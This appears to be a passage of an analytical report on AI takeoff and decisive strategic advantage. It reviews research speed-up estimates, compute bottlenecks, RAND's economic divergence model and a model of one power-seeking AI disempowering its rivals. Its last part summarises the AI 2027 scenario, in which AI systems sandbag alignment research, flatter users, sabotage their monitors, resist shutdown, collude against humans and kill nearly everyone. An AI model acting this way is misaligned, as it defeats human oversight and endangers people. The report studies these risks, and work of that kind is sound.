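If progress sped up tenfold, a project's one-year lead would shrink to about five weeks if it hoarded the same number of ideas. It would need ten times as many hoarded ideas to stay a year ahead. Kokotajlo concluded that when progress is widely shared, acceleration tends to make a decisive advantage less likely, which is nearly the opposite of his original argument.

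Kokotajlo did not give up the possibility altogether. He thought that doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough for a single company. He also quoted Christiano as agreeing that a major world power could pull ahead and win a war, though Christiano doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that a company might gain control of a government without fighting it.

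A faster takeoff favours the leader if most of the acceleration is private, and its rivals if most of it is public.

### How much faster AI research is becoming

Estimates of the present speed-up vary widely, but all are well below tenfold. The forecasting group AI Futures Project, which includes Kokotajlo, reviewed the evidence in August in its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026). Kokotajlo's median estimate was that AI doubles the speed of programming at leading AI companies. METR had measured a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, but thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to join the study. In an internal survey in April, Anthropic's staff estimated an average speed-up of 4 times. This is probably too high, as people often overestimate their own productivity.

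Programming is also only part of AI research. If it takes up half of a researcher's time and AI makes it four times faster, the whole job becomes only 1.6 times faster. Ryan Greenblatt of the safety group Redwood Research privately estimated a speed-up of 1.7 times for AI research labour as a whole. At that rate a three-month lead would produce a gap of about five months, even if the rival had no comparable AI.

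Kokotajlo estimates that the amount by which the programming speed-up from AI exceeds 1 doubles every five months. He expects AI to be able to replace a leading company's programmers when the speed-up reaches about 20 times. Going from 2 to 20 takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, so AI would reach that point in spring 2028. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at just under 30 percent, about twice the author's previous estimate.

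These forecasts come from people who study the subject full-time, but they rest heavily on judgement. AI Futures has also made very fast takeoffs less likely in its model by including the time needed to train a new system with each improved method. A laboratory might find ten times as many improvements in a month and still have to wait for its next training run to use them.

### Whether computing power limits the speed-up

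Faster research speeds up only some sources of AI progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) divides recent progress into three parts. The computing power used in the largest training runs grew about 4.5-fold a year, better training algorithms added a factor of 3, and improvements made after the main training run added roughly another 3. On a logarithmic scale, computing power accounts for about 41 percent of the total. If AI made the other two parts go ten times faster while computing power grew as before, overall progress would be about 6.3 times faster. A three-month lead would then equal about 19 months of progress at the earlier pace, instead of the 30 months if all three parts sped up tenfold.

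That calculation assumes that a laboratory can do ten times as much research without more computers. It may not be able to, since researchers test most ideas by training models. The result depends on how easily extra thinking can substitute for extra experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is zero, research needs labour and computing in fixed proportions, so ten times the labour with the same computers produces no more progress. When σ is 1 and the two inputs have equal weight, ten times the labour produces about 3.2 times the progress. At higher values, labour substitutes for computing more easily.

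*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) used data on four leading AI firms from 2014 to 2024 to estimate σ, which measures how easily computing power and research labour can replace each other. The main model implied that they are strong substitutes. A second model, which allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments, put σ at about zero, implying that they can hardly replace each other. The two models support opposite conclusions from the same data, so the data do not yet settle whether limited computing power would stop a runaway acceleration.

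Laboratories might also find ways around a shortage of computing power. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists several, including more efficient experiments, better predictions from small experiments and methods that need less computing. The paper also gives a reason to distrust past estimates of how much progress each extra unit of research produces. Research effort and computing power grew together, so some gains that people credit to software may have been possible only because of the added computing power. For example, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, gives large gains at high levels of training compute but relatively small ones at low levels.

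Human labour can be a bottleneck too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a range of tasks that all have to be done, some of which only people can do. Better AI makes each automated task cheaper and reduces the share left to people, but in the model that share never reaches zero. Reducing the share can matter more than cutting the cost of automated tasks. If people still have to do a tenth of the work at their old speed, and nothing else can make up for it, research can never go more than ten times faster, however cheap the AI is.

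A computing bottleneck would slow takeoff, but it would not necessarily make the race between laboratories more even. Access to chips would matter more, so a laboratory with better ideas but fewer chips could lose its lead to one that can run more experiments.

### RAND's model of a lasting lead

A leading developer can also use the money it earns from AI to stay ahead. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Tobias Sytsma (2026), an economist at the research organisation RAND, models this process. He defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that keeps reinforcing itself, so that the follower can't restore the balance in any useful length of time.

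The model has two competing economic blocs, which could be countries or alliances. It follows the gaps between them in three dimensions: the quality of their AI (*x*), how widely they use it (*z*) and how much hardware they have to run it (*h*). All three gaps are logarithmic. After any initial head start has faded, they change as follows:

rate of change of x = λ₁x + βz

rate of change of z = ρx + λ₂z

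rate of change of h = μy + λ₃h

Here *y* is the income gap, which depends on the other gaps. The λ terms describe how each gap changes on its own. A negative λ₁ means the follower catches up through imitation, and a value of −0.14 halves the quality gap in about five years. A positive λ₁ means better AI helps the leader build even better AI, as in an intelligence explosion. The other terms describe feedback between the dimensions. The leader learns how to improve its AI by using it widely (β), better AI has more uses (ρ), and higher income pays for more hardware (μ). If use outgrows the available hardware, the model limits its growth.

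When hardware is plentiful, capital adjusts quickly and λ₁ and λ₂ are both negative, the blocs converge if

λ₁λ₂ > βρ

and diverge if βρ is larger. In words, imitation and market saturation have to outweigh the loop between using AI and improving it. A leader can therefore pull away permanently even though its technology leaks and its AI does not improve itself. If λ₁ is positive, the blocs always diverge, because λ₂ is negative throughout the model and the inequality can't hold.

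When hardware is scarce, the income loop determines whether the gap grows. If λ₁ and λ₃ + μ are both negative, the blocs converge when λ₁(λ₃ + μ) is greater than βμ. Sytsma gives an example of a "stable gap" in which all three λ values are −0.15, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05. With plentiful hardware the blocs would diverge, since 0.0225 is less than 0.08. With scarce hardware they converge, since 0.015 is greater than 0.01. The shortage keeps the leader from exploiting its better AI. But if the leader puts enough of its income into hardware, the shortage holds back the follower instead. When hardware is plentiful, slow investment delays divergence but doesn't prevent it.

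Because nobody knows the true parameter values, Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. About a fifth converged. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, and 96 percent of those runs had a positive λ₁. Reaching that hundredfold gap took about ten years on average. Lengthening the initial head start from 3 months to 24 hardly changed how many runs converged, but it made hundredfold gaps more common.

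These figures shouldn't be read as probabilities, and Sytsma says plainly that they aren't forecasts. He drew λ₁ evenly from between −0.30 and 0.50, so about five-eighths of the runs had a positive value. The ranges for β and ρ also favour divergence. Even with the strongest imitation and saturation he allows, λ₁λ₂ is only about 0.11, and the product of two random numbers between 0 and 1 is larger than that about 65 percent of the time. The upper limit on λ₁ depends on the assumption that a quarter of the leader's software speed-up survives imitation. The inequalities are more useful than the percentages because they show what someone would have to measure.

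The simulations also suggest that a follower should act early. A moderately strong attempt to restrict the leader's computing and investment, made when the income gap reached fivefold, prevented a hundredfold gap in 68 percent of the runs without an intelligence explosion but 6 percent of those with one.

The model assumes that AI is reliable and stays under control, so it can't show whether either bloc would lose control. It can help show whether a second bloc would remain strong enough to matter in a loss-of-control scenario. It applies less well to companies, because they can rent computers from one another and hire one another's staff.

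### What lets followers catch up

A single number for imitation combines several different processes. Some would stop if the leader became more secretive, and others would be too slow to help followers catch up during a rapid takeoff.

Published research has recently closed gaps between developers within months. OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and kept most of the method secret. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model with similar abilities, and published its weights and an account of its training. Secrecy protected OpenAI's lead for about four months, after which other developers could start from DeepSeek's paper. A leader's secrecy is therefore of limited use if a follower finds the same method and publishes it.

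Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. California, where most leading American laboratories are based, generally does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. In mid-2025 Meta recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic with exceptionally large pay offers. Just over a year later it was close to the leaders on coding, though weaker overall. Meta was also spending heavily on computers, so its improvement can't be credited to hiring alone. The case suggests that even an expensive recruitment campaign takes a year or more to show results.

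A follower can learn from the leader's product through *distillation*, which means training its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The scale suggests that these companies found the outputs valuable, but it does not show how much the outputs contributed to their progress.

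A follower can distill only the models it can access. If the leader keeps a system private for three months while its research runs at ten times the ordinary pace, its public model could be 30 months of ordinary progress behind the private one. If leading companies "go quiet," as in Kokotajlo's scenario, followers would be unable to distill their new models or learn from their publications.

Stealing a model's weights would get around this secrecy. A thief who copied a one-month-old system would be one month behind, however far behind it had been before. In the worked example, the gap would fall from 30 months to 10 if the thief had enough computers to use the system as the leader does. If the stolen system could do AI research, the thief would also gain the speed-up.

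There is less public evidence on theft. In January 2026 an American jury convicted a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China, but the files were about chips and data centres, not model weights. In August, AI Futures doubted that Anthropic and OpenAI had reached "SL3", a security level meant to stop criminal hacking groups and disloyal employees, on the grounds that neither company was secure against its own AI agents. It allowed that model weights might be better protected than the companies' systems in general. Weak security against AI agents is also a reason to question Kokotajlo's expectation that leaks would not speed up along with research, since agents that can steal data would probably work faster during a takeoff even if human spies did not.

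Computing power is unusual because followers can often buy it, sometimes from their own competitors. Google agreed in October 2025 to supply Anthropic with up to a million of its AI chips. xAI, founded only in 2023, had built one of the world's largest AI computing clusters by 2025. Chinese developers have more trouble buying computing power because the United States restricts exports of advanced chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that China has roughly 12 percent of the world's AI computing power, though it is unsure of the figure. China's best models are nevertheless only months behind, which suggests that imitation has made up for much of the shortage.

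During a takeoff, a follower might not be able to build data centres fast enough to catch up. According to the sources that Sytsma reviews, building one takes between 1.25 and 5.5 years. If the leader's research were running at ten times the ordinary pace, the leader would make 150 months of ordinary progress before even the fastest of these projects was finished. A follower could rent existing machines much sooner, but only if their owners were willing to give up using them.

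## When a lead is enough for one system to defeat its rivals

A leading AI system could use its lead to attack rival systems before they can defend themselves. Bostrom thought a lead of some months could be enough. In their draft *The polarity problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein instead compare the length of the lead with the time an attack takes and the time a defence takes. They built this Lag-Attack-Defense model to work out whether one superintelligence or several would shape the future, and they think several would be safer for people.

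### The rule

The model has two AI systems that seek power and can plan. An attack is anything one does to permanently disempower the other. It fails if the other has already completed a defence and otherwise always succeeds. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use "takeoff" in a narrower sense than usual. It starts when a system comes into existence and ends when the system is pursuing its goals on its own and can plan and carry out an attack or a defence. Takeoff could therefore end well before the system becomes superintelligent.

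The model uses four durations:

- takeoff time (TT), the length of a system's takeoff;
- lag time (LT), from the start of the first system's takeoff to the start of the second's;
- attack time (AT), which a system needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack;
- defence time (DT), which a system needs after takeoff to plan and carry out a defence.

The first system starts work on an attack as soon as its takeoff ends, and the second starts work on a defence as soon as its own takeoff ends. Counting from the start of the first takeoff, the attack comes at TT + AT and the defence is ready at LT + TT + DT. The first system wins if

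TT + AT < LT + TT + DT

Takeoff time appears on both sides, so it cancels:

AT < LT + DT

If the leader attacks after its rival's defence is ready, both systems survive and the outcome is multipolar. To win, the leader needs a lead longer than the time an attack takes minus the time a defence takes (AT − DT). If an attack takes 60 days and a defence takes 20, the leader needs a lead of more than 40 days. If defence takes longer than attack, any lead is enough.

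Takeoff time cancels because the model gives both systems the same one, so a takeoff of two days or two years delays the attack and the defence equally. If the takeoff times differ, the condition becomes AT < LT + DT + (TT₂ − TT₁), where TT₁ is the first system's takeoff time and TT₂ the second's. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention that the times could differ if making a system safe slows its takeoff. Suppose a careful developer starts 60 days ahead but needs 200 days for takeoff, while a careless rival needs 100. The rival finishes 40 days before the careful developer.

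Bostrom thought the shape of a takeoff mattered as well. In an example that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein quote, takeoff lasts a year and the leader is six months ahead. The first nine months bring the system to a crossover point, where it starts to drive most of its own improvement, and the last three bring it to strong superintelligence. The leader therefore reaches strong superintelligence three months before its rival reaches the crossover. On the simple model, the shape of the takeoff makes no difference, because the inequality doesn't depend on how much stronger the leader is. But attack time is supposed to reflect a system's intelligence and resources, and a leader that has just improved so quickly could presumably attack sooner. Takeoff speed can therefore still affect the result through AT and DT, even though TT has dropped out of the inequality.

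### What the worked numbers show

Nobody knows these durations, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein first consider only their order. The leader is certain to win if LT is longer than AT, because its attack comes before the rival has finished takeoff. It is also certain to win if DT is longer than AT. At least one of these conditions holds in four of the six orderings. The probabilities below are for someone who is confident that the lag will be months and that attack and defence will take days, with defence about twice as fast as attack.

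| Order, longest first | Probability in the example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LT, AT, DT | 0.70 | Leader wins |
| LT, DT, AT | 0.20 | Leader wins |
| DT, AT, LT | 0.01 | Leader wins |
| DT, LT, AT | 0.01 | Leader wins |
| AT, LT, DT | 0.04 | Depends on the exact times |
| AT, DT, LT | 0.04 | Depends on the exact times |

The first four rows add up to 0.92, which is a lower bound on the leader's probability of winning because the leader might also win in the other two cases. For example, if AT is 10 days, LT is 6 and DT is 5, AT is the longest of the three, but the leader still wins because AT is less than LT and DT combined (11 days).

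The figure of 0.92 is an illustration, not an estimate. Assuming that the lag is months and attacks take days largely determines the result. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also use a second method, which gives each duration a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, and its results depend just as much on the assumed durations. With an average lag of 60, attack time of 6 and defence time of 3, the leader is almost certain to win. With averages of 15, 30 and 3, its chance is about 0.003. That second result depends on a standard deviation of only 3 for the lag. Raising it to 10, with everything else unchanged, raises the leader's chance to about 0.13.

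Scarce resources can also change the outcome. Suppose AT is 100, DT is 50 and LT is 51. The leader wins because AT is less than DT plus LT, which is 101. If a shortage of computing power makes attack and defence each take 50 percent longer, AT becomes 150 and DT becomes 75, but LT stays at 51. The leader then loses because 150 is more than 126. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that limiting access to resources makes a multipolar outcome more likely.

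This conclusion holds only if attack takes longer than defence and the lag stays fixed. When attack takes longer, a large enough slowdown will reverse the result for any starting values. In the example, just over 2 percent is enough because the numbers are so finely balanced. If defence takes longer, slowing both only widens the difference between them, and the leader wins however scarce resources become. If the shortage also slowed the laggard's development, the lag might grow by 50 percent, to 76.5, and the leader would win again, by 150 to 151.5.

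### Leads of one month and six months

The table below applies the rule to leads of 30 and 180 days. The attack and defence times are invented, and they cover a wide range because there is no good evidence for a narrow one.

| Attack time | Defence time | Lead needed | One-month lead | Six-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 days | 3 days | More than 3 days | Enough | Enough |
| 60 days | 20 days | More than 40 days | Not enough | Enough |
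| 300 days | 60 days | More than 240 days | Not enough | Not enough |
| 10 days | 45 days | Any | Enough | Enough |

Whether the lead is one month or six matters only in the second row, and in general only if attack takes between 30 and 180 days longer than defence. If both take days, a lead far shorter than the three months separating the best open-weight model from the best closed ones would be enough, and having several laboratories with similar capabilities would protect nobody. If attack takes most of a year longer than defence, even an unusually large lead would not be enough.

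The lead at takeoff is the one that matters, and it could be shorter than today's. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that AI companies cannot currently stop a determined state from stealing their models. Theft could cut a rival's lag to a few days, which would save the rival in the second row but not in the fourth, where the leader can win even without a head start.

### How long attack and defence take

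Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think defence probably takes longer than attack. Their evidence comes from computer security, where an attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed. If each side searches the defender's software and finds just one flaw, the two flaws are probably different, so the attacker can still get in.

But they also cite research suggesting that the advantage can pass to the defender as both sides invest more. Suppose the software has ten flaws and each side, working independently, has the same probability of finding any one of them. If that probability is 10 percent, the attacker has a 61 percent chance of finding at least one flaw that the defender missed. At 50 percent, the attacker's chance rises to 94 percent. At 99 percent, it falls to under 10 percent, because the defender finds nearly every flaw. Two highly capable AI systems would presumably search very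 thoroughly, so the case for a fast attack is weakest for the systems in the model.

Current data favour the attacker. According to Verizon figures in Zafran's *Patches Take Weeks, Exploits Take Hours*, the median organisation takes 43 days to fully fix software flaws that attackers are known to be using, up from 32. Zafran is a security vendor with a commercial interest in the problem, but the figures come from more than 13,000 organisations. Attacks are also getting faster. Schneier's *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026) quotes a programmer whose AI agents could find a way to exploit a flaw from only a rough idea of what it was, before a public fix was available. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI is measurably changing the pace at which people discover and exploit flaws.

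None of this measures AT or DT. Breaking into a server is much easier than permanently disabling a rival AI that may have copies in several countries. Much of the 43 days is probably organisational delay, which an AI defending itself would not face.

### When the leader can decline to attack

So far the leader always attacks. In a more realistic version, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein let it weigh the expected gains. Let *p* be the leader's own estimate of its chance of winning, including the chance that the laggard does not bother to defend. Let *V* be the value it places on winning, *F* the value of a failed attack and *N* the value of not attacking. The leader attacks if

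pV + (1 − p)F > N

which is the same as

p > (N − F) / (V − F)

Suppose a successful attack is worth 100 to the leader (V) and not attacking is worth 60 (N). If a failed attack is worth 40, the leader attacks whenever it thinks its chance of success is better than one in three. If a failed attack is worth −900, the leader needs to be more than 96 percent sure, so it would hold back if it put its chance at 92 percent. If failure is no worse than not attacking, any chance of success is enough.

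If a leading system attacks a rival and fails, the rival might refuse to trade with it, which would hurt more if the two were good at different things. The rival might also retaliate, or the two might end up in a long and damaging war. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect the consequences to be worse when there are more systems, since a failed attack on one could bring sanctions from many. Developers could also make winning less attractive, for example by building systems that place little value on the distant future and so have less to gain from getting rid of competitors.

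Nuclear deterrence works mainly because war would be so destructive, but it is unclear whether deterrence would work in a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models both situations. In a nuclear standoff, the threshold for striking first rises with the destruction a war would cause, and rises further if the victim can credibly strike back. The paper argues that nobody can credibly strike back in an AGI race, because the winner would dominate the loser in every domain. That is true if a lead does bring such dominance, which is the question the Lag-Attack-Defense model is meant to answer.

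The laggard has an easier decision. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that a successful defence is about as good for the laggard as never being attacked, and that an unsuccessful one is no worse than none. The laggard should then defend if a defence has any chance of working. This assumes that defence uses very little of the laggard's resources. If it used up half of the laggard's computing power, the laggard might reasonably risk going without one.

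### When the laggard can strike first

In the next version, either system may attack, defend or get on with something else. If the laggard attacks and the leader defends, the attack comes at LT + TT + AT and the defence is ready at TT + DT. The laggard wins if

LT + AT < DT

The lag is now added to the attacker's time. With the table's attack time of 10 days and defence time of 45 days, a laggard one month behind would win, since 30 days of lag plus 10 days of attack is less than 45 days, but a laggard six months behind would not.

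All this assumes that the leader is not attacking too. If both attack, the leader always succeeds first and destroys the laggard, which has no defence in place. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore expect the laggard to defend unless it is almost sure that the leader will leave it alone. They expect the leader to attack, because they rate a failed attack about as highly as a successful defence. That ranking is almost enough by itself to produce their conclusion about the leader, but it is hard to reconcile with the consequences of failure that they list. A leader that expected sanctions and retaliation would prefer a successful defence to a failed attack.

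In the model, the laggard also has to wait until its own takeoff is over, but human governments could act sooner. As *Against racing to AGI* points out, a country that feared falling behind could sabotage its rival's data centres or fire missiles at them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that countries would go that far. Policymakers with no experience of superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine them starting a war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless.

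### Uncertain positions and several rivals

The systems in the simple model know which of them is ahead. Real ones might not, since developers keep their best models private. Suppose a system knows the gap is 180 days but thinks it is equally likely to be ahead or behind. With an attack time of 60 days and a defence time of 20, it wins if it is ahead. If it is behind, its attack fails or the other system destroys it first. Its chance of winning is therefore at most 50 percent if its rival defends, whereas it would be certain of winning if it knew it was ahead. The uncertainty also gives it more reason to defend, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest keeping AI systems uncertain about their position.

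With several rivals, the leader has to satisfy AT < LT + DT for every one of them, and the closest rival will often be the hardest to beat. It must also divide its resources among the attacks, which makes each one slower. If it has a 92 percent chance against each rival and the results are independent, it has about a 72 percent chance of beating all of them when there are four, and about a 47 percent chance when there are nine. But if all nine run similar software with the same flaws, one method of attack might work on all of them, and the leader's chance of beating them all might stay close to 92 percent. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend more varied systems for this reason, though they admit that variety could make the systems harder to align.

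More rivals could still mean more fighting. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) reports 320 games of international conflict played by four language models. War broke out in 65 percent of the baseline games and in 81.3 percent of those with more players. This is consistent with the Lag-Attack-Defense model, which predicts only that one system is less likely to defeat all the others when there are more of them. The games are weak evidence about powerful AI, because language models are trained on a great deal of writing about international relations and may have been reproducing it.

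### What happens when the other assumptions go

The most consequential assumption is that outcomes are certain. In the simple model, an attack that comes an hour before the defence is complete succeeds, and one that comes an hour after fails, no matter how strong the two systems are. Economists who study conflict usually make the result a matter of probability. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention two formulas they could use. If *C₁* and *C₂* are the computing power that the leader and the laggard spend on the conflict, the leader's chance of winning could be

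C₁ᵐ / (C₁ᵐ + C₂ᵐ)

or

1 / (1 + e^(k(C₂ − C₁)))

where *m* and *k* determine how much an advantage counts. The first formula depends on the ratio between the two sides and the second on the difference.

Takeoff speed matters again under either formula, because faster growth turns the same lead into a larger capability gap. Under the ratio formula with m = 1 and capability in place of computing power, a six-month lead gives the leader a 59 percent chance of winning if capability doubles every year, and a 98.5 percent chance if it doubles every month. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that takeoff would matter under such a model, and leave open which kind of model is better.

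*Against racing to AGI* gives a reason to prefer the models that include relative strength. It argues that there may be no level of capability at which a one-step lead is enough to dominate a rival, and that a system might need to be at level 30 while its rivals are at level 15. If so, attack time depends on the size of the lead. An attack could take a few days against a much weaker rival and might not succeed at all against a close one.

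The choice of formula also affects whether the two systems could make a deal. Suppose the leader has a 92 percent chance of winning and each side would lose 5 percent of what is at stake by fighting. The leader can expect 87 percent from a fight and the laggard 3 percent, so both would prefer any settlement that gave the leader between 87 and 97 percent. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein still expect them to fight, mainly because the leader could accept the concessions and attack anyway. They add that if capability grows at least linearly, the leader's chance of winning stays the same or rises over time, so it would have no reason to stop wanting to attack. That is right for the difference formula but not for the ratio formula. If each system's capability grows by one unit a month, a leader with 12 units against 6 has a 67 percent chance of winning under the ratio formula, but only 57 percent a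 year later, with 24 against 18.

AI systems might also be better than people at keeping promises. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton suggests that they could let each other inspect copies of themselves, or jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out the agreement. But Clifton thinks this would be hardest early in takeoff. A system that spends time making itself transparent may fall behind, and the ability to start a destructive conflict may come before the ability to prove good intentions. Under the Lag-Attack-Defense model, the two sides would have to finish and verify the deal before the leader was ready to attack, which looks feasible if the leader needs 300 days to prepare and very difficult if it needs six.

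Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* later used a bargaining model to study conflict between AI and people. It finds that deals between them are especially likely to break down, partly because AI capabilities are hard to measure. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) is a little more hopeful about the case where governments worry about a leading country instead of a leading AI. It argues that the United States could reassure its adversaries that it would not use a decisive advantage against them, as long as they were not already confident that it would.

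The model also has only one round, in which each system chooses without knowing the other's choice. With more rounds, a leader whose attack failed would face a surviving rival that knew the leader was hostile. In the language-model games, every game ended in war when the players knew it would last exactly ten rounds. War broke out in 42.5 percent of games when the players could communicate, down from 65 percent. A model with a single round and no negotiation may therefore make conflict look more likely than it is.

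One reader of the draft objected, conversely, that a more realistic model would favour the leader, because it could use its information and resources in many ways that can't be modelled as a single attack or defence. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubt that dropping the remaining assumptions would change their advice. They may be right that worse consequences for failure and better defences always make a multipolar outcome more likely, but that doesn't establish how likely it is to begin with.

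They do not apply the model to people, who have no takeoff time or lag and no single piece of software that an attacker could disable. They think overpowering people would look more like a conventional war, so an AI system that had beaten every rival AI might still have to win a war against humans.

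## The same takeover scenario with one leader and with three

Two detailed scenarios have nearly the same plot but different numbers of leading companies. In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), one American company is months ahead of its domestic rivals when its AI turns against it. Steven Veld's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, January 2026) starts from the same plot but puts two American rivals only one month behind. In every ending of both scenarios, the strongest AI systems make a deal with each other, whereas in the Lag-Attack-Defense model a leading AI wins by disabling its rivals.

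### The story with one leader

Kokotajlo wrote *AI 2027* with four co-authors, including the forecaster Eli Lifland and the blogger Scott Alexander. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out the decisions of companies and governments. When they published it in April 2025, they thought 2027 was the most likely year for human-level AI, although their median estimates were somewhat later.

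The leading company is the fictional OpenBrain. In late 2025 its competitors are three to nine months behind. The leading Chinese company, DeepCent, is about six months behind in mid-2026.

OpenBrain concentrates on building AI that can do AI research. AI 2027 tracks the company's success with a "progress multiplier", which is how many times faster than usual its algorithms improve. The multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027, 10 in June, 25 in August and about 50 in September. AI 2027 treats better algorithms as about half of AI progress, so a multiplier of 10 makes overall progress about five times faster.

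For most of this time OpenBrain keeps its best models to itself. It withholds Agent-2, the model behind January's figure, partly because Agent-2 might be able to survive on its own if it escaped, and partly because the company prefers to use it for research. In July the other American companies release systems nearly as good as the one OpenBrain had in January, so they are still about six months behind, within the original range. They ask the government to slow OpenBrain down, without success.

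China narrows OpenBrain's lead when its spies steal Agent-2's weights in February, and by August DeepCent is two months behind. During those two months, the speedup that AI gives OpenBrain's algorithmic progress rises from 10 times to 25 times, so the lag equals between 20 and 50 months of progress at the pace without AI.

From March, OpenBrain's models reason in a numerical form that people can't read, instead of in English. Training mostly rewards them for succeeding at tasks, and it can reward honesty only where someone can check the answer. Agent-3 flatters its users and covers up its failures, but unlike Agent-4, which arrives in September, it isn't plotting anything. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about 50 times human speed, and their shared goals are to keep doing research, gain influence and avoid being shut down. Agent-4 has no reason to escape, because OpenBrain is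 about to let it design its own successor, which it plans to make loyal to itself.

OpenBrain gets some warning signs. When the company's older model adds random noise to Agent-4, Agent-4 does better on some alignment research, as if it had been deliberately doing that research badly. Tools that read its internal activity keep flagging thoughts about deception and takeover, but they also give false alarms, and none of the evidence is conclusive. In October a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo, and the White House responds by setting up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials. The safety team asks the committee to stop using Agent-4. Their opponents reply that the evidence is circumstantial and that DeepCent is only two months behind. The story then splits into two branches, depending on how the committee casts its ten votes.

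### If the committee carries on

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 builds Agent-5 to be loyal to Agent-4, and Agent-5 has a large part in designing the monitoring system meant to catch it. By November DeepCent is three months behind, and China's leader, who fears both American power and misaligned AI, offers large concessions for a pause. The American president sees no reason to stop while the United States is winning.

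AI 2027 places the loss of human control at about the end of 2027, and describes that as probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of keeping it. Nobody has died by then, and nothing dramatic has happened. Because people could probably still switch Agent-5 off, it makes itself indispensable to senior officials instead of attempting a coup, and by mid-2028 it has almost complete autonomy. In the terms of Bengio and colleagues, this is both active and passive loss of control, since Agent-5 sabotages the monitoring while officials hand it authority because its advice is so good.

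AI 2027 says its story would still make sense if Agent-5 were no better at lobbying than an ordinary corporate lobbyist. That is believable for the first few months, since most of the committee already wanted to go ahead. It is harder to believe for the next two and a half years, when nobody finds proof of a deception that involves every important institution in the country.

DeepCent-2, the Chinese system, is the only other party that understands what is going on. It is misaligned too, with different goals, and the two systems agree to support each other against the humans. Each urges its own country's military to arm against the other country. In 2029 they propose a peace in which both nations replace their AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. It is supposed to serve both peoples but actually serves the two AIs that designed it. In mid-2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological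 weapons.

The two systems don't trust each other, and the deal doesn't require them to. Each side gradually replaces its chips with ones that run only the new AI. If one side broke the deal after replacing 30 percent of its chips, it would have to fight that part of its own infrastructure as well as all of its opponent's. This is a more detailed version of the jointly built successor that Clifton suggested.

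### If the committee slows down

In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain cuts off Agent-4's shared memory, so its copies can communicate only in plain English, and brings in enough outside researchers to multiply its alignment expertise by five. The researchers question isolated copies separately, catch them in contradictory lies and shut Agent-4 down. OpenBrain then trains Safer-1, which reasons in readable English and has a multiplier of 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4.

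This caution uses up OpenBrain's whole lead, and by December DeepCent has caught up. But the president has used the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to close the advanced AI projects of the five next-best American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power rises from 20 to 50 percent, five times China's share. In this ending, the rival American companies matter mainly as a source of chips for OpenBrain.

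The extra chips restore OpenBrain's lead, and by February 2028 its multiplier is 200 to DeepCent's 150. In April OpenBrain has a superintelligence, Safer-4, which is aligned, though the humans can't be sure of that. Some alignment researchers beg for more time but don't get it, because DeepCent is too close. DeepCent can't risk a pause either, so it adopts an alignment method that is supposed to reduce performance only slightly, and the method fails.

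Even in the hopeful ending of AI 2027, China loses control of its AI. In July 2028 that AI, DeepCent-2, secretly offers to betray the Chinese government. Under the resulting deal, the American AI Safer-4 gets most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 gets the rest, with another Consensus-1 enforcing the terms. Safer-4 is controlled by a committee of ten to twenty American executives and officials who have more power than any government has ever had. AI 2027 leaves open whether they would give it up.

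### Which steps need the lead

*AI 2027* is a unipolar story by the definition used here, because OpenBrain is well ahead of every company except one that uses a model stolen from it. But several steps in the story depend on OpenBrain having a close rival.

| Step | What it requires of the race |
|---|---|
| OpenBrain withholds its best models and uses them for research | A long lead over American rivals |
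| Agent-4 becomes misaligned | Nothing; this could happen to any developer |
| Only weaker models from the same company can check Agent-4 | A long lead over American rivals |
| The committee votes to continue | A close Chinese rival |
| Agent-5 becomes the government's adviser (*control is lost here in the race ending*) | One supplier far ahead of the others |
| DeepCent adopts a cheap alignment method (*control is lost here in the slowdown ending*) | A close rival that DeepCent fears |
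| Two AI systems divide the future | A second system strong enough to be worth a deal |

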